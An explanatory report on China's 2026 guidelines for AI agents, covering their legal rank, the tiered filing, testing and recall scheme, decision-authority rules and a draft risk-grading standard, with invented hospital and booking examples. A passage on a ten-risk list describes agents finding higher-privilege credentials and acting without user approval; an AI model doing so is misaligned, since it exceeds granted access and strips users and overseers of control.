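# China's 2026 rules for high-risk and low-risk AI agents, and how a software agent could be recalled

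## The May 2026 guidelines and their legal force

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents (the guidelines), a policy document of 38 clauses and China's first on the subject. An AI agent is software that acts for its user, for example by booking a flight when a chatbot would only suggest one. The issuing bodies are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and has led the writing of most Chinese AI rules; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications and industry. Under the guidelines, agents in sensitive fields and key industries would be subject to filing with the authorities, testing and recall if faulty, while everyday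 and office uses would be left mostly to companies, platforms and industry bodies. The guidelines rank below law and do not bind companies on their own, so the obligations have to come from other instruments.

### Why the three bodies acted

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) stated the reasons for the guidelines in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published the same day. In it, a CAC official said that phone assistants, software "stewards" on other devices and cloud-based agents were already in large-scale use. The official said that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions created risks of leaking private information, taking actions the user never authorised, and behaving in ways the user could not control. These risks grow with the agent's access. For example, an agent that has a payment password can spend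 money if it misunderstands a request, while a chatbot would just produce a wrong sentence.

The other motive is to promote the use of agents. The guidelines implement the "AI+" policy of August 2025, in which the State Council (2025), China's central government, set a target of more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart terminals and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are AI-equipped devices such as phones, computers, cars and wearables. The sentence setting the target does not specify whether it counts people, firms or devices. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* includes the views of Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, who reads the guidelines as a supporting document meant to advance that target in 2026, the year between the policy's release and its first deadline. Wang thinks they are aimed at governments,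 public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, which need some rules before they pilot and roll out agents.

Agents had also become a matter of economic security. Just over two weeks earlier, the office that reviews foreign investment had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy.

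Adoption has continued since. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw brought agents to wide public attention in early 2026, and that by November the telecoms company ZTE had more than 80 agents at its Nanjing plant. These agents decide which box goes to which point on the production line and when. ZTE says the monthly distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000.

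### What counts as an agent

The guidelines define agents in one sentence as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) opens with a pre-installed phone agent that answers WeChat messages, orders takeaway and books flights. Such an agent can use all five abilities in one task. Suppose a friend writes that dinner in Chengdu is on Friday. The agent reads the message (perception), remembers that its owner avoids early departures (memory), picks a flight (decision-making), works through the airline's app and perhaps asks the owner a question (interaction), and pays (execution).

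The definition sets no minimum for any of the five, and no threshold for users or computing power. It covers both ZTE's warehouse scheduler and the phone assistant, and several later clauses extend to "embodied agents", meaning robots, in shops, elder care and disaster rescue. The definition also describes agents as a form of AI "products and services" without specifying which they are, which matters for product recalls.

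The three bodies' chosen word for an agent, *zhinengti* (智能体, roughly "intelligent entity"), is a fairly recent choice. DigiChina's *Lexicon*, a Stanford glossary, found it alongside *zhineng daili* (智能代理, "intelligent agent") in official and academic writing, and concluded that the definition was still taking shape.

### The four parts

The measures fall into four areas, listed in the official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A statement of principles precedes the measures, and a short section on implementation follows them.

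Clauses 1 to 4 cover the foundations: better models and tools, technical standards, and early research on an "intelligent internet" where agents would register, carry digital identities and declare what they can do. Clause 3 includes support for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

Clauses 5 to 14 cover safety. Clause 6, probably the most concrete, divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make once the user has authorised it, and those the agent may make by itself, though the user keeps the right to know about these and the final say. Geopolitechs explains that, for product design, this makes whether an agent may place orders, delete files or email customers a regulatory question. Other safety clauses cover behavioural guardrails, traceable records of what an agent did, poisoned data, unsafe plug-ins, third-party testing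 and industry self-discipline. Clause 11 contains the tiered system and the only mention of recall.

Clauses 15 to 33, half of the document, list 19 settings in which the three bodies want agents to be used. These range from scientific research and power dispatch to credit approval, diagnosis, court files and public tenders. The last five clauses cover open-source development, agent stores, pilot programmes and expansion abroad.

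By this count, ten of the 38 clauses are about safety, and many are worded softly. Officials are to "explore" blockchain records, "study" security testing and "encourage" self-regulatory codes. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and the share of clauses about safety supports that description.

### The ladder of Chinese legal instruments

National rules in China have different legal ranks. The Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties that a rule of each rank can create for companies that ignore it.

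| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Penalties it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | All kinds |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Measures on internet information services (2000) | All except loss of personal liberty |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Warnings, public criticism, limited fines |
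| Policy opinion | State Council, ministries or agencies | The guidelines | None |

The guidelines are in the bottom row. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practitioners, describes them as a policy document that shows where regulators want to go, and adds that China has no dedicated rules for agents. The "AI+" policy above them is also an opinion rather than an administrative regulation. However, it comes from a more powerful body, and the provincial governments and ministries it addresses will be under pressure to meet a 70% target.

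An administrative regulation, one row up in the table, can impose licensing duties that a policy opinion cannot. On 3 July 2026 the CAC opened a consultation on a revision of the regulation listed there, the internet information services measures. According to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the draft would forbid anyone to run an internet information service without official approval, and would let the authorities restrict or ban blacklisted serious offenders. Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the broadcaster that such services now take the form of agents as well as apps. Some agent providers could therefore face a licensing duty if the State Council adopts the draft.

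A policy opinion can still have effects, because ministries can use their powers under other instruments to the same end. On 6 November 2026, the MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables that ship with an agent installed. Zhou (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the ministry wants risk assessment and better testing as part of network-access management, and that makers must draw up a plan and submit it to experts before pushing online upgrades to devices already in use. The notice also has a low legal rank, but its force comes from the network-access licence that the Telecommunications Regulations, an administrative regulation, already require for such devices.

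### No start date, no penalties, no appeal route

Chinese instruments with legal force normally end with an article that sets the date they take effect. The guidelines instead end with a section called "Safeguard Measures", in which the three bodies undertake to coordinate with other authorities, refine supporting policies, create indicators for the development of agents, and monitor and adjust as they go. The full text sets no start date, transition period, fine, suspension or other penalty, and it gives companies no route of appeal.

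Clause 14 comes closest to imposing a sanction. It provides for credit ratings of firms in the agent business, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for technology abuse, induced consumption, false advertising and the concealment of defects. But industry organisations would run the ratings, firms would join voluntarily, and the word "lawful" implies that any power to punish must come from other statutes. Clause 11 similarly relies on existing laws, regulations and standards for filing, testing and recall.

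The guidelines provide no appeal route, but a company could still use the ordinary procedures for challenging official decisions if an authority made a decision against it. The authority would need a legal basis outside the guidelines for that decision. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company that sues over such a decision can also ask the court to examine the policy document behind it.

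China's binding Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They are separate from the guidelines and cover chatbots that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Some commentary mistakenly says that the guidelines became enforceable on that date.

The confusion between the two is understandable. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) presents AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI as three regulatory developments of July 2026, although the ethics measures had applied since March and the agent guidelines dated from May. The vocabulary added to the confusion. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that two large Chinese chatbot services would close their "agent" features on 15 July, and some of the users who objected spoke of long-term companionship.

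### Filing, mandatory standards and recall

Filing (*bei'an*) means a company submits a product's details and safety documents to an authority, which records them. China has required it since 2022 for recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion, and later extended the requirement to generative AI services for the public.

A mandatory standard is a technical specification that products must meet by law. Its number begins with GB. The number of a recommended standard begins with GB/T, and regulators often consult these standards but cannot enforce them as such. One mandatory standard for AI already exists, GB 45438-2025, which covers how to label AI-generated content.

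In a recall, the responsible company removes a defect from products already in use, by repair, update, replacement or return. Withdrawal means only that the company stops supplying the product, whether or not it remedies any harm the product has already caused. The guidelines mention recall but don't define it, so a reader has to take the meaning from product law, which developed around physical goods.

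### Binding law that already covers agents

China has no special rules for agents, but three general statutes apply to them: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI, which commits the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a statutory basis. Departmental rules, which rank below the statutes, cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, content labels, ethics review and, since July, companion services.

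An agent's legal obligations depend on what it does and who uses it. The law firm Reed Smith advises that a company offering an agent to customers or other outsiders will probably count as serving the public, and must then complete both algorithm filing and generative-AI filing. Breaches of the AI and algorithm rules can bring fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), shutdown orders and the loss of a business licence. Privacy law applies even to internal use. Many agents work from screenshots, so they collect whatever is on the screen, including personal data that never appears in their output, and the company must give notice and get consent for that data too. If the agent relies on a model hosted abroad, the rules on data exports may also apply. Companies must report security incidents to the regulator within four hours of detecting them.

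These rules only partly fit agents. They deal mostly with content, data and network security, and Legal 500 considers them poorly suited to problems specific to agents, such as a user losing control of an agent and who pays when that happens. Reed Smith likewise finds that current law does not clearly establish how to divide liability among the agent's developer, the model provider, the company that deploys the agent and the employee who started it.

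China has no general AI law, which might settle some of this. In a legislative plan released on 8 May, the same day as the guidelines, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise at a press conference on 3 November. Scholars have written model laws, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require licences for high-risk AI. The government had not published a draft of its own when Legal 500 surveyed the field.

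## What the guidelines say about high-risk and low-risk agents

Clause 11 sets out the whole tiered system in three sentences. It gives the criteria for sorting agents, then covers the upper tier (sensitive fields and key industries) and the lower tier (low-risk fields such as entertainment and office work). Commentators often conflate it with clause 3, on technical standards, and clause 6, on the decisions an agent may make by itself, which has led to several common claims about China's "high-risk agents".

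### The upper tier

Under Clause 11, officials are to govern agents in tiers according to application scenario and potential impact. A scenario is a particular use in a particular setting, such as reading brain scans in a hospital. Potential impact is the harm that could follow if the agent goes wrong. These criteria can conflict, since an agent that reorders printer paper for a hospital works in a sensitive setting but can do little damage, while an assistant on a private phone may be able to empty a bank account. The clause doesn't explain how to measure impact or resolve such conflicts. Its other two sentences sort agents by field, so an agent's tier depends mostly on its scenario.

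In the upper tier, the CAC and the "relevant" sector regulators first decide together which scenarios are open to agents. The sector regulator would presumably be the National Health Commission in health and the National Financial Regulatory Administration in banking. A health regulator could, for instance, allow agents to book appointments and draft scan reports but not to prescribe.

The principles at the start of the guidelines suggest doing this by "proceeding from the easy to the difficult and step by step" (先易后难、循序渐进), as the newsletter Sinocism gives the phrase in English. Clause 37, however, encourages speed, because it calls for opening key scenarios in critical sectors through pilot programmes. Regulators will therefore feel pressure to admit agents as well as to restrict them.

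Clause 11 then lists filing, testing and recall as measures for these fields. The words "such as" precede the list, so regulators could add others. But the clause creates no powers, so a bank regulator that wanted to order a recall would have to use a power it already holds or rely on a new rule that grants one.

### The lower tier

For low-risk fields, the clause promises better tools for evaluating and testing agents, and relies on four softer methods. In a compliance self-assessment, the company checks its own product against the rules. For information reporting, the clause does not specify who reports what to whom. It could mean routine reports from companies to the CAC, or only notices of incidents. Platform management makes app stores and agent stores responsible for what they carry. Industry self-regulation means codes that companies write for themselves, such as the convention that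 20 organisations launched at Wuzhen in November, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

The lower-tier methods do not include recall. If a faulty entertainment agent harmed its users, clause 11 would provide at most for a platform to remove it, and any duty to repair the product would have to come from general law.

### Two translations

Small differences in translation change what the tiers appear to require. Geopolitechs and the news site Coinlive both published clause 11 in English. Coinlive translated its version from a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

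| Subject | Geopolitechs | Coinlive | What depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the upper tier | "permissible application scenarios" | "open scenarios" | Whether a use that regulators have not listed is forbidden |
| Filing | "filing requirements" | "registration" | Whether readers confuse it with the registration platform in clause 4 |
| Recall | "product recalls" | "recall of problematic products" | Whether a product must have a fault before a recall |
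| Fields in the lower tier | "daily entertainment and office work" | "daily life and entertainment, and routine office work" | Whether shopping and travel belong there |
| Platforms | "platform governance" | "distribution platform management" | Whether the duty reaches platforms for building agents |

"Filing" and "registration" are both common translations of *bei'an* (备案). "Filing" is safer here because clause 4 separately proposes a registration platform for agents, and a reader of the Coinlive version could easily confuse the two.

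The choice between "permissible" and "open" has larger consequences. "Permissible" suggests a closed list, so a hospital could use an agent only for purposes the regulators had approved. "Open" could also mean that officials encourage certain uses of agents and leave the rest to ordinary law. Only a published list of scenarios, with a statement of what happens outside it, would settle which reading is correct.

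The heading of clause 11 describes the framework as both "tiered" and "classified", a standard pair of terms in Chinese regulation (*fenji fenlei*, 分级分类). *Fenji* means ranking things by level, and *fenlei* means sorting them by kind. The body of the clause mentions only tiers.

### Which fields are sensitive?

Filing and recall appear in clause 11 of the guidelines, which refers to "sensitive fields and key industries" without naming any. Under clause 3, the state supports the writing of mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public safety, but the clause does not call these fields high-risk or mention filing or recall. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* combined the two clauses in what became the usual summary, that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, filing and recall,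 while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves.

The inference behind the summary is reasonable. If the three bodies want legally binding standards for agents in healthcare, they probably regard healthcare as sensitive. But other readers have drawn up different lists:

- AlgeriaTech names healthcare, finance, transport and public safety, which drops media from the fields in clause 3 and adds finance.
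- Geopolitechs, in the commentary before its translation, expects stricter treatment in finance, healthcare, government services, courts, transport, energy and public security.
- The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes energy, agriculture, public transport, healthcare, the judiciary, e-government, education and banking as "critical sectors" among the application scenarios.

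Healthcare, transport and finance are on all three lists. The Hong Kong note also describes clause 3 as encouraging mandatory standards in specific sectors for the Agent Interconnection Protocol, a common language for agents. Clause 3 promotes that protocol, but in a separate sentence from the one on mandatory standards.

Finance, courts and government services are the hardest fields to classify because the text of the guidelines does not place them in either tier. All three are among the 19 application scenarios (clauses 21, 30 and 29 respectively), but those scenarios encourage the use of agents and do not assign risk tiers. None of the three is among the examples in clause 3.

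Finance will very probably end up in the upper tier. The scenario in clause 21 is about controlling risk. Hualong's *银行智能体守牢风险底线* (2026), an article on bank agents, quotes the clause in Chinese, which calls for agents that better identify risks in credit approval, transaction monitoring and account security. An agent that misses a fraud or flags an honest borrower can do serious harm, and banks already have a powerful regulator. The state's standards programme also suggests that finance will be in the upper tier. According to Zhu in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026), the market regulator and the MIIT are coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, which include safety standards for finance, education, health and emergency management. This selection differs from the one in clause 3.

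The CAC had already written separate guidance on using AI models in government services, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which was translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The CAC encourages offices to use AI for paperwork and prediction, but warns them against careless adoption and urges lower-level governments to share the systems of those above them. An agent that helps to approve permits would raise similar concerns, with the added risk that it acts on a mistake.

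Clause 30 envisages agents in the courts that organise case files, review evidence and help draft legal documents. Clause 11 would have the CAC decide on such uses with the relevant regulator, but the Supreme People's Court supervises China's lower courts, and no ministry regulates them as an industry. Clause 11 does not specify how it would apply to the courts.

### Missing pieces

The most obvious gap is that clause 11 covers sensitive fields and low-risk ones but nothing in between. In the Coinlive translation it covers "some" low-risk areas, which would leave the others out too. Many of the 19 scenarios fit neither category well. An agent that marks homework, advises a farmer on pesticides or handles a claim for unpaid wages is not entertainment, and it may not belong to a "key industry" either. A company building such an agent cannot tell from the guidelines whether to prepare a filing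 or a self-assessment.

The guidelines also set no numerical thresholds, so they don't distinguish an agent with 200 users from one with 200 million, or an agent that can spend 50 yuan from one that can spend 500,000. "Potential impact" could justify treating them differently, but regulators would have to set the thresholds.

Clause 11 sets no deadlines for any stage. It gives no date by which regulators must publish the open scenarios and does not specify whether testing comes before launch, after it or both. AlgeriaTech refers to mandatory "pre-deployment testing" and advises companies to prepare their filing documents before late 2026. Preparing early may be sensible, but neither the test timing nor the date comes from clause 11.

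Clause 11 does not define the problem products that would be subject to recall. The phrase could mean a product with a safety defect, one that breaks content rules, or one that merely works badly. Clause 14 mentions companies that conceal "defect information" without defining it, and clause 2 calls for tools to block "non-compliant" behaviour, which is broader than a defect. Clause 11 also does not name an authority to order or supervise a recall. It assigns the measures jointly to the CAC and sector regulators. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which runs the existing product recall system, did not issue the guidelines, and clause 11 does not mention it.

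Local governments had not filled these gaps by the autumn. Beijing adopted ten measures on agents, but on supervision they commit the city only to "explore" a tiered and classified system, as Sun reported in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). Beijing was better placed than any other city to publish a working list, since companies there had by then filed 259 large models.

### Clause 6 and the agent's own decisions

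Clause 6 makes a separate distinction between decisions reserved for the user, decisions the user authorises and decisions the agent takes alone.

These are kinds of decision, not levels of risk. A single agent will usually make or prepare all three kinds within one task, so the agent as a whole doesn't fit into any one of them. An autonomous decision can be trivial, such as which of two web pages to open first, and an authorised one can be grave, such as transferring a family's savings. Clause 11 covers where the agent works and what harm it could do, while clause 6 covers how much of the work it does without a person, so they are best treated as separate axes.

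*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supports this separation. It treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, distinct from the agent's capability and its operating environment. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a crude one run unsupervised.

Clause 6 contains no table and does not assign specific actions to any of its three kinds of decision. It does not settle, for example, whether an agent may submit a government form or approve a loan by itself, two of the questions that Geopolitechs raises. Companies therefore have little to audit their products against, though AlgeriaTech advises them to treat the clause as an emerging engineering standard and audit against it. AlgeriaTech also calls the clause a "three-tier decision model", which could lead readers to match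 the three kinds with high, medium and low risk, but clause 11 has no middle tier.

On 6 November the China Industrial Internet Research Institute published a list of ten risks in the use of agents. One of them, "unauthorised autonomous action", illustrates the practical concern behind clause 6. An agent looks for credentials with higher privileges and uses them to continue its task without asking the user, so it moves a decision across the clause 6 boundary by itself. People's Daily Online quoted the institute's warning that such behaviour leaves no approval record and can trigger dangerous operations such as deletion.

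### Three agents on both axes

The examples below are invented, and the placing of each decision is an illustration, since regulators have not published any.

Suppose a patient tells a hospital triage agent that she has had chest pain since the morning. The agent asks about her age, breathing and medical history, judges how urgent the case is, recommends a department and books a slot. Clause 26 encourages the gradual development of agents for consultation before diagnosis, so the three bodies want products like this. Healthcare is also the field most likely to count as sensitive, and under clause 11 the agent belongs in the upper tier. Regulators would decide whether agents may do triage, and the supplier should expect filing, testing and possible recall.

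On the clause 6 axis, the patient alone should decide whether to share her medical records. The agent could need her authorisation to book the slot, and it could choose its own follow-up questions. The dangerous step is judging urgency. If the agent does this alone and mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient's right to the final say protects her very little, because she came to the hospital for that judgement. A careful hospital would have a nurse confirm it. Clause 6 refers only to the "user" and does not specify whether that is the patient, the nurse or the hospital.

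Two products in the same tier can differ widely in autonomy. CCTV News, in *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026), reported on an agent at Beijing Tiantan Hospital that drafts reports on brain CT scans. The agent works in a sensitive field, but a doctor still makes the decision. The hospital produces 400 to 500 of these reports a day. Reading one scan by hand takes 15 to 20 minutes, while the agent drafts a report in under a minute, with an overall accuracy of nearly 90%. Liu Yaou, the head of radiology, said that doctors recheck the reports and correct anything the agent has missed or described poorly. If the accuracy figure is the share of reports that need no correction, doctors correct roughly 40 to 50 a day.

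The owner of a travel-booking agent on a phone might ask it for a Friday flight to Chengdu for less than 1,200 yuan. The agent compares flights by itself, asks her to approve its choice, and then pays. If she has already authorised purchases under that limit, it may pay without asking again. It can lose her money or give her passport number to the wrong website, so it has more power over her affairs than the Tiantan agent has over a patient's.

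A ticket-buying assistant probably still belongs in the lower tier, particularly if "daily life" is the right translation. Clause 22 groups online shopping, navigation and bill payment with office work as ordinary uses of phones and computers. Transport is one of the upper-tier fields in clause 3, but the transport scenario in clause 19 covers traffic supervision, dispatch and vehicle management, none of which the assistant does.

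Even in the lower tier, this agent still faces official testing if it ships with the phone. The MIIT notice of 6 November covers devices with pre-installed agents, and Zhou reported that it strengthens control over how such agents use permissions and carry out tasks. It also encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps, so an airline could refuse. These requirements depend on the device the agent comes with, regardless of the sector.

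The last example is a general office agent. A software company sells it to thousands of customers to summarise documents and to draft and send emails. One customer is a hospital, where a clerk uses it to write letters telling patients their test results and how to prepare for surgery. Clause 11 lists office software as low-risk, but this use is in healthcare, and a letter with the wrong fasting instructions or the wrong patient's results could cause real harm.

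If the hospital's use puts the product in the upper tier, almost every general-purpose agent will end up there, because at least one customer will be a hospital or a bank. If the label "office software" keeps it in the lower tier, suppliers can avoid filing by describing their products broadly. Regulators could instead attach the duty to the use, so that a hospital files its letter-writing system and a law firm using the same product files nothing. This fits the wording of clause 11 best, since officials are to decide on scenarios, but it would make the hospital answerable for software that it did not build and may be unable to test properly.

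Recall makes this harder because clause 11 refers to recalling products, and the hospital and the law firm have the same product. A fault that matters only in patient letters could lead to a recall for everyone or a repair for hospitals alone.

Clause 6 helps only partly. The clerk can let the agent draft freely but require her approval before it sends anything. She can probably also switch on automatic sending, which would make the agent more autonomous without changing the product the supplier tested. The patients who receive the letters are not the agent's users, so the right to know in clause 6 does not clearly cover them.

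### Sorting by use or by capability

The argument for sorting agents by use is that the harm they can do depends heavily on how they are used. An invented drug dose is harmless in a short story but may kill someone if it appears in a discharge letter. Sector regulators also know their fields and have inspectors and legal powers in them. The approach suits Chinese practice, which Legal 500 describes as "small-incision" legislation, meaning targeted rules for particular technologies, uses and risks as they appear. Han Xia, who helps lead an MIIT advisory committee on communications technology, told a conference in July that governance of connected agents should take full account of how risk differs between scenarios, according to Zhu.

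The objection to sorting agents by sector is that a general-purpose agent has the same abilities in every sector. An office agent may have access to a company's email, files and passwords, and that access is equally dangerous whether the company makes shoes or medicines. Someone planning fraud or automated attacks, which clause 10 is meant to prevent, would also have little reason to choose an agent that regulators had tested for hospitals. Sorting by capability would catch powerful agents in any sector. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association has a draft standard of this kind, *Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026).

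Capability alone is a poor guide to risk. Classifying agents by capability would put a very capable holiday-planning agent in the high-risk tier and could leave out a simple agent that sorts emergency patients badly.

Much of the disagreement is about whether external limits on agents will hold. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access, and shut it down. If those limits work, an office agent can do damage only within the office, and its sector is a fair guide to its risk. If agents can find credentials that nobody gave them, as the Industrial Internet Research Institute warns, sector is a much weaker guide. The warning is a reason to doubt that sorting agents by sector is enough, though it does not show how often such failures happen.

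An industry guide published in June combines the two methods. Cao and Xiang describe it in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the drafting. The guide assigns assistant agents one of five levels based on the strength of their security, and adds requirements for sensitive uses. In finance, a person must review any operation that moves money. In healthcare, an agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor's, and patient data must be kept strictly separate. The hospital with the office agent would choose a product with a suitable security level and meet the healthcare requirements for its letters, while the law firm could use the same product without meeting those requirements. The guide is voluntary, so the hospital doesn't have to do either. Regulators could reach a similar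 result under clause 11 by giving real weight to potential impact, which the clause lists as a criterion but barely uses.

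## How an agent's risk level could be graded

Clause 11 makes potential impact a criterion for sorting agents but does not explain how to measure it. A draft national standard could provide a method. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published the draft on 15 July 2026. It covers how to classify and grade the security of AI applications, including agents. A company would sort its application by type, rate its risks on five levels and give the whole application the level of its worst risk. The draft has no legal force, and any final version would probably be a recommended standard, which is voluntary.

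### The draft's method

*Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) summarises the draft as a series of steps. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes them in more detail. The steps fall into two stages, classification and grading, terms that also appear in clause 11's heading.

In the classification stage, the company describes its application under three headings:

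- **Scenario:** the sector and setting, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services.
- **Task:** what the application does there, with content generation, decision support and autonomous control among the types.
- **Intelligence:** how capable and how autonomous the system is.

Clause 11 has no equivalent of the second heading. A hospital might use one agent to write leaflets and another to adjust a drug pump. A scheme based only on sector would treat both alike as healthcare agents, although the first generates content and the second controls a machine.

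In the grading stage, the company assesses how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The five possible levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. "Derivative" risks are the wider social effects of AI, such as job losses. China Briefing considers this a broader view of harm than the EU AI Act's, so a company that has already assessed its product for Europe could reuse some of that work but would have to add to it.

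The overall level follows the "highest and strictest" principle, so an application with low risks in four domains and a major risk in the fifth is a major-risk application. Averaging the ratings would let a supplier lower the overall level of an application with a lethal risk by adding harmless features. But under this principle a single exaggerated rating can set the overall level, so it works well only if assessors rate each risk similarly.

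Companies would also have to repeat the grading as the application changes. This matters more for agents than for most software, because a new plug-in or wider permission can make an agent far more powerful without any change to the underlying model.

### Who would grade, and whether they would have to

The draft is written for developers and operators, so the companies that build and run an application would grade it themselves. They know the system best, but they gain from a low grade if regulators later attach duties to high grades. China Briefing already advises companies to design products "around a target tier". That is good advice if it leads a company to add human checks or remove a dangerous permission, but less so if the company only changes the product description.

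National standards of this type are generally recommended, not mandatory, according to China Briefing, so regulators could consult the standard but not enforce it. State-owned enterprises and regulated sectors may still require it in their tenders before any law does, and a supplier that sells mainly to public hospitals would then have to follow it in practice.

The consultation's closing date is uncertain. China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 and notes that 14 months is unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the same date and lists the draft as "in consultation". But 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, the usual minimum for a Chinese national standard, so the year is quite possibly a mistake that one source copied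 from the other or both copied from a third. If 2027 is correct, companies can still comment; if 2026 is correct, the consultation has closed and TC260 is probably revising the text. Expert review and formal approval come after that, so in December 2026 the standard is very probably still a draft either way.

### Grading the hospital triage agent

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example, as operator, grades its triage agent by the draft's method. The figures and ratings here are invented.

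The hospital first classifies the agent. The scenario is healthcare, and the main task is decision support, because the urgency ranking determines how soon somebody sees the patient. Booking is closer to autonomous control, because the agent changes the hospital's schedule by itself. The agent's intelligence is moderate because it chooses its own follow-up questions and operates one outside system but cannot prescribe drugs.

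The hospital then goes through the five domains and rates the worst risk it finds in each.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the agent to fill the clinic with false bookings | Low | Moderate | General |
| Information | One patient's medical history appears in another's conversation | Low | High | Relatively serious |
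| Physical world | The agent ranks a heart attack as indigestion | See below | Very high | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | A patient takes a low ranking as an all-clear and goes home | Medium | High | Relatively serious |
| Ethics | The agent understands dialect speakers less well and ranks them too low | Medium | High | Relatively serious |

The physical risk is the hardest to rate. Suppose 400 patients a day use the agent, and 2% of them, or eight, need treatment within the hour. If the agent ranks one in 200 of these urgent cases too low, it will miss one every 25 days, or about 15 a year. The chance of a dangerous miss in any one consultation is only one in 10,000. A supplier that counts by consultation could therefore call the risk improbable, while a hospital that counts by year would call it almost certain.

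The names of the draft's upper four severity levels closely resemble those in China's regulation on workplace accidents, where an accident with fewer than three deaths is normally "general" and one with at least ten is "major". If assessors borrowed those thresholds, no missed heart attack that killed one patient would be graded above "general", however often the agent repeated the error. The table instead counts repeated deaths from the same cause as one large harm, which seems the better reading for software because every copy of an agent can make the same error.

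Under the highest-and-strictest principle, the agent's overall level is major, the fourth of five levels. Averaging its five ratings would have put it at the third level.

The hospital could lower the grade by having a nurse confirm every ranking. If the nurse caught nine in ten of the errors, the agent would cause one or two dangerous misses a year instead of 15, and the hospital might reasonably lower the physical risk to relatively serious. The agent's overall grade would then drop to the third level. To lower it further, the hospital would also have to reduce the information, cognition and ethics risks, which are all at that level. The hospital would need evidence that the nurse catches nine in ten errors, because a person who approves 400 rankings a day can start to approve them by habit.

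Human control may become mandatory. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes a June draft healthcare guide under which physicians remain the decision-makers in medical practice. If TC260 adopts that wording, a nurse's confirmation might not be enough for some triage decisions.

With the grade settled, the hospital could look for a product with matching protection. The voluntary industry guide of June 2026 also has five levels, but a higher level means better protection, whereas in the TC260 draft it means greater danger. Cao and Xiang explain that the guide's L1 stands for basic security and its L5 for an agent that can withstand advanced, persistent attacks. Assessors determine the level by reviewing documents, checking configurations and running penetration tests, in which they try to break in.

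### From Framework 2.0 to the draft standard

TC260 developed the five levels in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that it has published every September since 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading AI systems. Version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, graded risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, on five levels from low to extremely serious. The official announcement described this only as "exploring risk grading methods", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 was by then inviting experts to help write the grading standard, so the July draft is a planned continuation of the framework.

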